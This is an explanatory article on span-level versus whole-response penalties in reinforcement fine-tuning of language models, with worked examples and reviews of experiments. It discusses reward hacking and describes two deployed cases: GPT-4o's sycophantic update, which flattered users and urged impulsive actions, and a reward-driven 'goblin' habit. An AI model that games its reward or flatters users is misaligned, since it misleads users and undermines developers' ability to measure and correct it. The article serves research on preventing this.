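# Span-level penalties in reinforcement fine-tuning and their effect on reward hacking

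## Whole-response rewards and how models game them

Reinforcement fine-tuning is a late stage in training a language model. The model samples responses to prompts, a scorer rates them, and an update makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score normally covers the whole response. When only one part of a response is faulty, developers can either lower the whole response's score or attach a negative reward to the faulty words, which is called a span-level penalty. The choice matters for reward hacking, an old problem with scoring in which training raises the score without improving what the score should measure.

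### The training loop

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one and adds it to the text. Researchers call the model a policy when they treat it as a rule for assigning probabilities to possible next tokens.

Before reinforcement, developers have usually trained the model to imitate good answers, so that it replies to a question instead of merely continuing the text. In each round of reinforcement, the model (called the policy) writes one or more responses to a prompt, the responses are scored, and the scores are used to update its parameters. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a similar process for ChatGPT, in which the company rates each response with a set of reward signals, then makes higher-rated responses more likely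 and lower-rated ones less likely.

The scorer is often a reward model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes how developers build one. People compare answers to the same prompt, and a second language model learns from those comparisons to give any text a single number. This second model is usually a copy of the one that has learned to follow instructions. For mathematics or code, a program can instead check the final answer or run tests, and another language model can act as judge. Laboratories mix these sources. OpenAI, for example, considers whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, in line with its written rules of behaviour and popular with users, and it notes that the relative weight of these signals shapes the resulting model.

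A score of 0.6 is good on a prompt where the policy usually gets 0.3, but poor on one where it usually gets 0.8. Training therefore uses the advantage, which is how much better or worse a response or a single token did than expected. A positive advantage makes the sampled tokens more likely, a negative one makes them less likely, and the size of the advantage determines how strongly. Two widely used algorithms differ mainly in how they estimate the advantage.

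Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced the older of the two, PPO, and tried it on simulated robots and Atari games. It maximises

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big)\Big]$$

Here $A_t$ is the advantage of token $t$, and $\rho_t$ is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the response. Clipping limits how far one batch of responses can move the model. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, there is no further gain from raising the probability of a token with a positive advantage by more than 20%, or from lowering the probability of a token with a negative advantage by more than 20%. Schulman and colleagues tested this setting on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores normalised so that a random policy gets 0.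 The average score was 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 without it, and the negative score was due to a collapse on one task.

PPO calculates advantages using a value model, a second network that predicts at every token what reward the response will finally receive. In an example diagrammed in Lambert's book, the response receives a reward of 0.73 at its last token, and the value model's predictions rise from 0.45 at the first token to 0.73 at the last. The first token therefore has an advantage of 0.28, and the last has an advantage of zero because the prediction already matches the reward. Each token gets its own advantage, but its accuracy depends on the value model's predictions. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), DeepSeek's paper on its mathematics model, points out that the reward usually arrives only at the last token, which makes it difficult to train a value model that is accurate at every token.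 The value model is also typically about as large as the policy, so it adds substantially to the memory and compute needed for training.

*DeepSeekMath* proposed GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, which does without the value model. For each prompt the policy writes a group of $G$ responses, and the advantage of response $i$ is

$$A_{i,t}=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

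where $r_i$ is its score and std is the standard deviation of the group's scores. The subscript $t$ is there for form's sake, since the right-hand side does not depend on it: every token in a response shares one advantage. Suppose that four responses score 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation about 0.22, so their advantages are roughly +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Training then makes every token of the first response more likely in its context and every token of the last one less likely, with the same kind of clipping as in PPO. With 64 responses per question, *DeepSeekMath* raised a model of 7 billion parameters from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, two standard sets of mathematics problems. Crude credit assignment evidently does not stop a model from learning.

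Both algorithms also commonly include a KL penalty, which keeps the policy near a reference model, usually the model as it was before the reinforcement stage. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. PPO subtracts $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ from the reward at each token, where $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ are the probabilities that the current policy and the reference model give to that token, and $\beta$ scales the penalty. If the reference model gives a token a probability of 0.1 and the policy now gives it 0.2, the logarithm of the ratio is 0.69, and with $\beta = 0.04$ the penalty is 0.028. GRPO puts the penalty directly in the training objective instead of the reward.

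PPO training has thus long penalized individual tokens, but the penalty grows with distance from the reference model, whether the change is for better or worse. This KL penalty has also become less common. Lambert reports that much of the training code for reasoning models switches it off entirely, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which trains models to use tools in mathematics, leaves it out of its objective. Clipping then still limits each step, but no term in the objective limits how far the policy moves from the reference model over many steps.

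### Reward hacking in two deployed models

Any score a developer can compute is a proxy for something the developer cannot compute. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) write the true objective for a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ as $r^\star(x,y)$, and the measured reward as $\tilde r(x,y)$. Reward hacking occurs when optimisation shifts probability towards responses that do well on $\tilde r$ and badly on $r^\star$. A slightly wider definition is more useful for language models: raising the measured reward without improving what it was meant to measure. This includes padding an answer with filler because the reward model gives longer answers higher scores, even if the filler does not make the answer worse.

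Early in training the problem may not show, because a higher score tends to go with a better answer. As optimisation continues, the policy starts to produce kinds of text that were rare in the reward model's training data. There, easily produced signs of quality, such as length, deference or tidy formatting, can affect the score more than quality itself. Wang and colleagues also stress how much information a single score discards, since a valid proof and a fabricated one can get the same score. Similarly, an answer with one bad sentence may score the same as one that is mildly mediocre throughout.

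Two cases from ChatGPT show this in practice. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) lists both as recent examples of reward hacking in the training of frontier models, though OpenAI does not call either of them that in its own posts.

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT‑4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it markedly sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users also tend to reward agreement. OpenAI believes that the changes, taken together, weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. An earlier OpenAI post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes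 the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback and calls the resulting answers "overly supportive but disingenuous".

No pre-launch evaluation tracked sycophancy. Offline evaluations looked good, and in a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model, as one would expect when its fault was pleasing them. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway on the basis of the user data. After watching early usage, including user feedback, for two days, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began a full rollback on Monday.

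The case is evidence about how much one reward signal weighs against another, and it is weak evidence even for that. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial individually. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and it does not report running the same update with only the thumbs signal removed.

The other case is sillier, and OpenAI traced it much further. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models, starting with GPT‑5.1, began mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After GPT‑5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began to look for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked for the word to be added to the list. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch,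 and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but the increases did not seem alarming at the time.

The habit grew with GPT‑5.4, and further analysis found it concentrated among users who had picked a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT. That setting produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, about 27 times its share. OpenAI then compared outputs from reinforcement training that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs from the same task that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style scored the outputs with creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined. Nobody had intended to encourage goblins, but mentioning them was an easy way to earn a reward meant for playful language.

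The habit also spread to samples without the Nerdy prompt, where mentions rose over training by nearly the same proportion, although the reward applied only under that prompt. OpenAI thinks that reusing the model's outputs as examples in later training helped entrench the habit. It retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of training data. GPT‑5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause, and OpenAI had to add an instruction to its coding tool Codex to suppress mentions of goblins.

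"Reward hacking" fits the goblin case a little awkwardly. One goblin in one answer may well be playful, as the reward intended. The problem was that goblins appeared in so many answers, which a scorer that evaluates one response at a time cannot measure. The case does provide unusually direct evidence about the scorer, because OpenAI compared outputs with and without the creature words on the same tasks. But OpenAI did not try penalizing just the creature word, or just the flattering sentence in the earlier case, so neither case shows whether such a penalty would have worked.

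### One faulty sentence, two places for a penalty

Take a small example. Someone asks how to store leftover cooked rice, and the policy answers in five sentences:

1. Cool the rice quickly and put it in the fridge within an hour.
2. A shallow container with a lid works best.
3. Rice stored this way is guaranteed to stay safe for two weeks.
4. Reheat it until it is steaming hot all the way through.
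5. Throw away any rice that has stood out overnight.

Four of these are ordinary advice. The third is wrong, and it is wrong with complete assurance.

Suppose this is the response that scored 0.8 in the group of four above, and the developer wants to deduct 0.5 for the third sentence. The developer can apply a whole-response penalty, which subtracts the 0.5 from the overall reward and leaves 0.3. The group's mean and standard deviation change too, and under GRPO the response's advantage falls from +1.34 to about −0.51. That negative advantage applies to the whole text, including the good advice about reheating. Alternatively, the developer can keep the 0.8 and attach −0.5 only to the tokens of the third sentence. *DeepSeekMath* also tried a version of GRPO with rewards inside the response, in which a model scores each step of a solution and the reward is applied at the end of that step.

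Either way, a detector has to find the bad sentence or at least notice that the response contains one. The detector may be a list of banned words, a classifier, a probe that reads the model's internal activations, or another language model acting as judge. Some kinds of fault are harder to detect than others. The rice answer contains an overconfident claim, one that asserts more than the evidence supports, and a detector needs knowledge from outside the text to catch it. If the third sentence only repeated that the rice should go in the fridge within an hour, the fault would be repetition, which a program can find by comparing the sentence with what came before. If it called the user an idiot for leaving rice on the counter, that would be an explicit violation, a breach of a rule that the developer can state in advance, and a detector could often identify it from the sentence alone. Dangerous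 instructions and insecure code are also explicit violations, though they can be harder to recognise.

Experiments on penalties often change the detector, the size of the deduction and its placement all at once, so an improvement could come from any of them. A cleaner comparison changes only the placement. For example, the detector flags the third sentence of an answer, about rice, and the deduction is 0.5 in both conditions. The experiment then compares the effect on the model of applying that deduction to the whole answer with the effect of applying it only to the third sentence.

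## How a penalty on one span changes the model

With rounder numbers, the rice answer from earlier receives an overall reward of 1.0, and the developer wants to apply a penalty of 0.6 to sentence 3, the false promise that the rice will keep for two weeks. Before each update, the training software converts the reward and the penalty into a credit for every token. Like an advantage, this credit sets the direction and strength of the update.

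The simplest method subtracts the 0.6 from the score of the whole answer, so every token gets a credit of 0.4. Another method places a reward of −0.6 at the last token of sentence 3 and the 1.0 at the last token of sentence 5, then gives each token the sum of the rewards at or after it. Sentences 1 to 3 then get 0.4, while sentences 4 and 5 get 1.0. The developer can also lower the credit of sentence 3 and leave the other sentences at 1.0.

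All these credits are positive, so using them directly would make even the false sentence more likely. Training therefore subtracts a baseline from each credit, which here is the average credit that the same sentence gets across all answers. Suppose that half of the policy's answers contain the false sentence and that every answer earns 1.0 before the penalty. The table shows the credits in an answer with the false sentence, with the credit minus the baseline in brackets.

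| Placement of the penalty | Sentences 1 and 2 | Sentence 3 | Sentences 4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 0.4 (−0.3) | 0.4 (−0.3) | 0.4 (−0.3) |
| End of span | 0.4 (−0.3) | 0.4 (−0.3) | 1.0 (0) |
| Span only | 1.0 (0) | 0.4 (−0.3) | 1.0 (0) |

In answers without the false sentence, the bracketed numbers have the opposite sign.

### Moving the penalty without changing the goal

Whole-response and end-of-span placement look like different lessons, but on average they push the policy in exactly the same direction. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, write the policy gradient, the direction in which the model's parameters should move, as

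$$g=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \Psi_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big]$$

where $s_t$ is the prompt plus the text so far, $a_t$ is the next token and $\Psi_t$ is that token's credit. They list several choices of $\Psi_t$ that all give the same $g$. One is the total reward of the whole sequence, which corresponds to whole-response placement. Another is the reward that follows the action, which corresponds to end-of-span placement.

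The two differ only in sentences 4 and 5, where whole-response placement includes the −0.6 and end-of-span placement leaves it out. By the time the policy writes those sentences, the penalty $P$ is a fixed number. Its average effect on any later token is

$$\mathbb{E}_{a_t}\big[P\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\big]=P\sum_{a}\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(a\mid s_t)=P\,\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

Because the probabilities of all possible next tokens sum to 1, a penalty that applies whichever token comes next cannot favour one continuation over another.

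A small example shows how the penalty's effects cancel on average. Say the policy continues with "Reheat it until it is steaming hot" 70% of the time and "Warm it through gently" 30% of the time, and the penalty is 0.6 either way. Sampling the first changes its logit (the raw score from which the model computes its probability) by −0.6 × 0.3 = −0.18. Sampling the second changes the first option's logit by +0.6 × 0.7 = +0.42. The average change is 0.7 × (−0.18) + 0.3 × 0.42 = 0. Any single sample still pushes the policy one way or the other, and training has to average over many samples to remove that noise. With a sensible baseline, placing the penalty at the end of the span removes the noise at once, as the zero in the table shows.

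If the total penalty is equal and the detector reads only the text so far, moving the penalty to the end of the bad sentence affects the variance of the updates and the speed of learning, but not which policy is best. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (Brown, Wells and colleagues, 2025) makes a related point about training from human feedback: treating the complete answer as one action is equivalent to treating each token as an action, as long as the algorithm does not discount later rewards.

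Span-only placement changes the goal because it doesn't penalize earlier sentences for making the fault more likely. Suppose sentence 2 sometimes ends with a remark about keeping the rice for a long time. The false promise follows 80% of the time with the remark and 10% of the time without it, so the expected penalties are 0.48 and 0.06 respectively. Whole-response and end-of-span placement therefore both discourage the remark. With span-only placement, sentence 2 gets 1.0 either way, so the policy keeps producing the remark that often leads to the false promise.

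### Avoiding the answer or replacing the sentence

If a correct version of sentence 3 exists, the best policy under a whole-response penalty is to give the full answer with that sentence corrected, which earns 1.0. That policy is hard to reach in training, however, and a common worry is that the model will learn to stop answering instead.

Suppose a brief refusal earns 0.5, and the policy currently includes the false promise in 95% of its full answers. A full answer then earns an average of 0.95 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 1.0 = 0.43, so training makes refusals more likely. Training also corrects sentence 3, and once the false promise appears in fewer than about 83% of full answers, answering earns more than refusing. If refusals become dominant before then, the policy rarely writes sentence 3, and training has few chances to correct it. This can still happen when the penalty is placed at the end of the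 span, because the first sentence of the answer is penalized by the same amount on average either way.

With span-only placement, the opening sentence gets 1.0 whatever happens later, so the policy should learn to keep answering and to repair or drop only the false promise. This is a problem when the policy cannot find a correct replacement. By the developer's own scoring, a full answer that always contains the false promise is worth 0.4, less than the 0.5 for a refusal, yet span-only placement still favours the full answer. With whole-response or end-of-span placement, the policy should instead learn whichever option has the higher total, which may mean repairing the sentence, leaving it out or declining to answer.

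A penalty lowers the probability of the sampled words but doesn't specify what should replace them. The freed probability goes to the alternatives, mostly to those that were already likely. Suppose the policy completes "safe for" with "two weeks" 70% of the time, "one day" 20% and "a month" 10%. One update with a credit of −0.6 and a step size of 1, applied directly to the three logits, changes these to about 64%, 25% and 12%. The probability of "a month", a worse claim, has also risen. It will keep rising until the policy samples that claim and the detector flags it, or until the correct claim receives a positive reward.

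### Discounts and value models

PPO, the older of the two algorithms described earlier, usually estimates advantages by a method that Schulman and colleagues introduced in the 2015 paper, generalised advantage estimation. It starts from the surprise at each token,

$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$$

which is the reward received now plus the value model's new prediction of the reward still to come, minus its old prediction. The advantage is a weighted sum of this surprise and the later ones:

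$$\hat A_t=\sum_{l\ge 0}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}$$

The discount $\gamma$ shrinks later rewards. The second parameter, $\lambda$, sets how far ahead the estimate uses actual rewards before relying on the value model. At $\lambda=1$, the estimate uses all the actual rewards, which makes it accurate on average but noisy. At $\lambda=0$, it uses only the value model's prediction error at the current step.

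The position of the penalty makes no difference if there is no discount and the value model is accurate. Before sentence 3, the value model predicts 0.7, since half of the answers will incur the penalty. With end-of-span placement, the surprise at sentence 3 is −0.6 + 1.0 − 0.7 = −0.3. With whole-response placement, no reward arrives yet, but a value model that detects the false promise lowers its prediction from 0.7 to 0.4, so the surprise is again −0.3.

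If the value model does not recognise the false promise, its prediction under whole-response placement stays at 0.7 until the final score of 0.4 arrives, so the whole prediction error of −0.3 falls on the last token. If sentences 4 and 5 total 25 tokens and $\gamma\lambda$ is 0.95, the end of sentence 3 gets only 0.95²⁵, or 28%, of that error, about −0.08. Most of the error falls on the sound advice about rice left out overnight. End-of-span placement avoids this because the detector has already located the fault, and the value model only has to predict the ordinary reward still to come.

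Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) calculate the same effect for *Text2Grad*, their method for turning written critiques into rewards for phrases. With $\gamma\lambda=0.95$, a reward given 20 tokens before the end weighs about 2.8 times as much as the same reward given at the last token. They present this as nearly threefold more effective credit assignment, but their calculation holds the value model's predictions constant, and the factor of 2.8 also makes a penalty larger. An experiment that moves a penalty under such settings therefore changes its effective size as well as its placement.

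Schulman and colleagues explain that a discount $\gamma$ below 1 biases the gradient however good the value model is, whereas $\lambda$ below 1 does so only when the value model is wrong. Developers of language models can avoid the first bias by setting $\gamma=1$, as Brown and colleagues say they always do in this setting, but inaccurate value models are harder to avoid.

### Normalised scores and detectors that read ahead

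GRPO has no value model, but its normalisation breaks the equivalence in another way. If a group has four answers that each earn 1.0 and one contains the false promise, a whole-response penalty of 0.6 leaves scores of 0.4, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.0. The mean is 0.85 and the standard deviation is about 0.26, so the faulty answer's advantage is −1.73. A penalty of 0.06 would give the same advantage, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the penalty when the penalty is the only difference between the scores.

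If all four answers contain the false promise, they all score 0.4, so their advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing about the fault. A penalty of 0.6 subtracted from the advantages of the flagged tokens after normalisation keeps its size and works in both groups. Local penalties in GRPO get this benefit from skipping the normalisation. A developer could get much of it by subtracting 0.6 from the advantage of every token in the faulty answer after normalisation, which would be a fairer comparison for the local penalty.

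The equivalence also depends on the detector reading only the text up to the end of the flagged span, but many judge models read the complete answer first. If sentence 4 said, "In fact, two weeks is far too long; eat it within a day", the judge might waive the penalty because of the correction. The answer would then score 1.0 with the correction and 0.4 without it, so whole-response placement would reward correcting the mistake. With end-of-span placement, sentence 4 gets 1.0 in both cases, so the policy would learn to avoid the false promise but not to correct it after making it.

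According to the 2015 paper, a trainer can subtract any baseline from a token's credit without bias if the baseline depends only on what came before the token. Leaving the penalty out of sentences 4 and 5 is equivalent to subtracting a baseline of −0.6 there. If the detector reads ahead, that baseline depends on the sentences whose credit it adjusts, which violates the condition. Applying the penalty at the last token that influenced the detector's decision fixes this. With a list of banned words, that token is the end of the word. If a judge needs the whole answer, the penalty goes at the end of the answer, which makes end-of-span placement the same as whole-response placement.

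### One charge or many

So far the answer has contained one falsehood, but suppose sentence 5 is false too. A yes-or-no penalty, which depends only on whether the response contains a violation, still deducts 0.6 and leaves a reward of 0.4, so the second falsehood doesn't lower the reward further. A penalty for each violation deducts 1.2 and leaves −0.2.

The choice between a yes-or-no penalty and a penalty per violation matters more when the policy errs often. Under a yes-or-no penalty, a false sentence adds to the penalty only if all the other sentences are true. If an answer has five sentences and each is independently false half of the time, the other four are all true in one case out of 16. A false sentence therefore adds less than 0.04 to the penalty on average, compared with 0.6 under a penalty per violation. If each sentence is false only 5% of the time, the other four are all true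 in 81% of cases, and the two penalties work almost alike. In a 50-sentence answer with the same error rate, the other 49 are all true in only 8% of cases. A yes-or-no penalty is therefore weakest for long answers and for policies that violate the rule often, as they usually do at the start of training.

A penalty for each violation can lead the policy to leave out useful content, because every additional sentence is another chance to incur it. If a piece of advice would add 0.02 to the overall reward but has a 5% chance of a 0.6 penalty, the expected penalty is 0.03, so leaving the advice out gives a higher expected reward. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), which studies rewards written by language models for tasks where success is rare, describes the reverse case, in which a bonus given at every step can favour longer attempts or a delayed finish. A one-time bonus avoids this accumulation,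 though it can still change which attempts earn the highest reward.

The developer also has to decide what counts as one violation. Text2Grad gives −1 to every token in a bad span, so a 30-token sentence receives ten times the total penalty of a three-token phrase, regardless of which does more harm. The same problem affects comparisons between whole-response and span penalties when the whole-response condition makes one deduction for any number of faults and the span condition deducts for each fault. On the answer with two falsehoods, the span condition would penalize the model twice as much, and that alone might produce a better result.

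### Potential-based shaping

Reinforcement learning has a standard test for whether an extra reward leaves the best policy unchanged. It uses a potential $\Phi(s)$, a number attached to each state, which for a language model is the prompt plus the text so far. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) gives the definition that goes back to Ng and colleagues in 1999. The extra reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ must have the form

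$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Without a discount, these rewards sum over a complete answer to the final potential minus the initial potential, because the terms in between cancel. The initial potential depends only on the prompt, which the policy does not control. If the final potential is zero for every answer, the extra rewards shift the total for all answers to a prompt by the same amount, so the ranking of policies does not change. This holds even if the potential is a poor measure of progress. Schulman and colleagues show that the advantages stay the same too, and *RED* (2024), which spreads a reward model's score over the tokens of an answer, relies on the same result to argue that the direction of the gradient does not change.

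The rice answer fits this scheme if the potential is zero until the text contains the false promise, −0.6 from then on, and zero again at the end of the answer. The shaping reward is then −0.6 at the end of sentence 3 and +0.6 at the end of the answer. When this is added to a whole-response penalty of 0.6, the +0.6 cancels that penalty and leaves a penalty of 0.6 at the end of sentence 3, exactly as in end-of-span placement.

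A shaping reward gives back whatever it subtracts, so on its own it can't make a fault lower the total reward. If the overall reward already falls when an answer contains a false promise, shaping can provide that signal earlier without penalizing the promise twice. If the reward model fails to lower the score for false promises, or even raises it, the developer needs a penalty that changes the best policy. The invariance result doesn't protect against making that penalty too large or targeting it poorly. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* claims no invariance guarantee for its own rewards, because they include penalties for stagnation and don't have the required form.

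The guarantee has conditions besides a potential of zero at the end. *Length Value Model* (2026), which predicts how much text remains to be written, says that the reward and the shaping term must use the same discount and that the potential must stay fixed while the policy trains. If the potential changes along with the policy, it says, the standard result no longer applies directly. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping* cites a later proof that covers potentials that change over time. The two are compatible because the later proof still requires the rewards to cancel in sequence, so it does not cover a detector whose verdicts simply drift during training.

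*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) shows how to get a suitable potential from a reward model. An ordinary reward model learns to score only the last token, and its outputs at earlier tokens are mostly noise. Nikulkov adds two terms to its training so that the score at each token predicts the final score from the text so far. The change in score from one token to the next then serves as that token's contribution, and the contributions add up to the final score. When a response listed the first ten Fibonacci numbers with a 10 in place of the 8, the score dropped sharply at the wrong number and partly recovered as correct numbers followed. With the added terms, the largest model's scores halfway through two responses predicted the better one 88.9% of the time, up from 60.1%. Its accuracy at the last token barely changed. However, the scores only approximate the intended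 predictions. They also measure how an answer is likely to end, which can differ from how good the text is so far.

Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe a method that needs fewer resources. It spreads the final score over the tokens in proportion to the reward model's attention weights, which are the weights the model used to combine the tokens into that score. In three settings, they found that training was faster and more stable, and that the final policy was sometimes better. They also argue that the method is potential-based shaping and therefore cannot change which policy is best.

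That argument is weaker than it looks, because its potential is the finished answer's score multiplied by the share of attention on the tokens so far, and when the policy samples its words, the text so far determines neither. The potential is also not zero at the end. In practice, the method mixes the spread-out score with the ordinary final score so that the total for each answer stays constant, which preserves the ranking of complete answers. But a token's credit can still push training in the wrong direction. Suppose the policy can end an answer with word X, which gives a final score of 1.0 and receives 10% of the attention, or with word Y, which gives 0.5 and receives 90%. If the method spreads the entire score by attention, X receives 0.1 and Y receives 0.45, so training favours the worse ending. An even mix with the ordinary final score fixes this case, giving X 0.55 and Y 0.475. The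 underlying fault, which also affects judges that read ahead, is that the reward for early tokens depends on later words.

### What experiments have measured

According to this theory, placing the penalty better should speed up learning, while the detector and the size of the penalty should determine what the policy learns. Two sets of experiments are relevant, though neither isolates the effect of a penalty for violations.

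In Text2Grad, GPT-4o writes a critique of each response and then marks the phrases that help or harm it most. An 8-billion-parameter model learns to produce the same critiques and marks. During reinforcement fine-tuning, each token gets a reward of +1 if it is in a good phrase, −1 if it is in a bad phrase, and 0 otherwise. These rewards and a KL penalty replace the overall reward.

Wang and colleagues compared Text2Grad with ordinary PPO on summaries of Reddit posts, using ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a summary written by a person. Text2Grad scored 0.291 and PPO 0.262. The paper's text reports a gain of 6.7 points over PPO, but the scores differ by 2.9. A version that labelled individual tokens instead of phrases scored only 0.196. Its labels covered about 70% of tokens, many of them verbs and function words, against about 30% for the phrase labels. The finer signal was evidently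 no better, but the two versions flagged different text, so the finding concerns the detector at least as much as the placement of the signal.

The researchers also varied the weights within a phrase. Lowering the weight steadily from full to a tenth gave a score of 0.253, and giving full weight only to nouns and verbs gave 0.237. Both schemes also reduced the total reward per phrase, by 45% in the first case, so the lower scores may be due to the smaller total.

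The most useful comparison is with a version of Text2Grad that keeps the phrase rewards but drops the reasoning and the critiques. Average accuracy on Python programming was 66.1% for full Text2Grad, 62.5% for PPO and 59.2% for this version. On AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, the scores were 34.7, 32.4 and 28.6. This version still beat PPO on summaries, and narrowly on two other tests. Placing rewards on specific phrases therefore gave no dependable advantage when the detector was worse. Even with critiques, fewer than half of the tokens that the detector marked as bad on general questions were also labeled bad by GPT-4o, and the detector found only 22% of the tokens that GPT-4o labeled bad.

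In one programming example, the policy replaced a penalized span, as the theory predicts. The task was to check whether two strings of brackets balance when joined in either order, and the policy's first attempt never tried joining them. PPO gave the whole program a score of −2, and after several updates the program still lacked the check. Text2Grad marked the faulty loop, and according to the paper a single update rewrote only the highlighted lines. This is only one example, and the researchers picked it. The critique reached the policy only as numbers, so the correct check must already have been among the continuations it could plausibly write.

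Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test of local credit in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, with 1,668 training runs on six small models. Their main method cuts each solution to a mathematics problem into six segments. At each cut, it samples four continuations and calculates the success rate, which is the fraction that reach the correct answer. The sampled rates are close to what the ideal value model described above would give. A segment's credit is the change in success rate from its start to its end, and the experiments add this credit to GRPO's usual advantage.

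On a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the local method's accuracy was 1.5 percentage points higher than plain GRPO's after the same number of updates. But the continuations took up 91% of all generated text. When both methods generated the same number of tokens, the local method made 50 updates to plain GRPO's 584 and finished 14.3 points behind. With equal training time, it was 7.8 points behind. A less compute-intensive version, which uses a small learned model to predict the success rates, roughly tied with plain GRPO at equal tokens and was about a point behind at equal time. A separate study gave four local methods as much training time as plain GRPO, and none outperformed it.

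The same researchers also varied the weight of the local credit while keeping the number of updates equal. At weights from 0.25 to 1, accuracy stayed within three points of plain GRPO. At a weight of 5, it fell 12.4 points behind, although the local credit still pointed almost exactly in the right direction when they checked it against fresh samples. The loss therefore came from the size of the credit alone, and it was several times larger than any gain from better placement.

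These runs train models to give correct answers in mathematics, and the local credit measures progress towards a solution. A penalty for a banned phrase or a false claim carries information that the overall reward may lack, so it could help more than the local credit did here, where the gain was 1.5 points. It can also take far less time to compute. A word list takes almost no time to run, and Text2Grad's detector, which reads every answer and writes a critique, added 9 to 11% to the time for each training step.

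## Penalties for toxic, unsafe and insecure passages

Local penalties seem best suited to explicit violations, because a detector can often identify these from the text alone. Researchers have tried local rewards and penalties on toxic language and insecure code, and have built detectors that mark where a response becomes unsafe. The toxicity experiment comes closest to changing only where the reward or penalty is applied.

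### A toxicity score after every sentence

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, trained GPT-2 large, then already an old model, to continue web text without becoming toxic. The prompts came from a collection of 100,000 sentence-length openings that tend to make GPT-2 produce offensive text. The detector was Perspective, a widely used classifier that rates the toxicity of text from 0 to 1.

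In the whole-response condition, the policy received a single reward at the last token, $1-P(y)$, where $P$ is Perspective's score and $y$ is the complete continuation. In the other condition, the software called Perspective after every sentence and rewarded that sentence with the fall in the score:

$$r_j=P(y_1,\dots,y_{j-1})-P(y_1,\dots,y_j)$$

When these rewards are added up, the scores in the middle cancel:

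$$\sum_{j=1}^{n} r_j=P(\varnothing)-P(y_1,\dots,y_n)$$

$P(\varnothing)$, the score before the policy has written anything, is the same for every continuation of a given prompt, so the total differs from the whole-response reward only by a constant. Suppose the score starts at 0 and three sentences take it to 0.05, 0.45 and 0.40. The sentence rewards are −0.05, −0.40 and +0.05, which sum to −0.40. The whole-response reward is 0.60. The difference is 1, and it would be 1 for any other continuation of the same prompt.

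This is potential-based shaping, with the negative toxicity score as the potential, so without a discount the reward in both conditions favours the same policy. Both conditions also share the weakness that harmless text dilutes the score. This is why the third sentence earned 0.05 even though the insult in the second sentence is still there.

The sentence rewards gave better results than the whole-response reward on both main measures, toxicity and perplexity. Wu and colleagues sampled four continuations per prompt and averaged the highest toxicity score across prompts. GPT-2 scored 0.192 before this training, 0.130 after training with the whole-response reward and 0.081 with sentence rewards. Perplexity, a rough check on fluency, measures how improbable the text is under a larger model. Perplexity rose from 9.58 to 11.75 with the whole-response reward, but only to 9.77 with sentence rewards.

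The two runs differed in their settings as well as in placement, because the researchers tuned each condition separately. The whole-response run used a KL weight of 0.3, which held the policy closer to the original GPT-2, and the sentence-level run used 0.1. Wu and colleagues report that a higher KL weight makes the text more fluent but also more toxic, so part of the gap in toxicity may come from this setting. It can't explain the gap in fluency, because the whole-response run produced less fluent text despite its higher KL weight. The two runs also used different values of $\lambda$ in PPO's advantage estimates. Placement probably did improve the trade-off between toxicity and fluency, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the drop from 0.130 to 0.081 it explains.

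As the theory predicts, toxicity fell much faster during training with sentence rewards. End-of-span placement should help most when the value model is inaccurate, and the value model here was smaller than the policy to save memory. The size of the effect is still a little surprising, because the continuations were at most 48 tokens long, which leaves room for only a few sentences.

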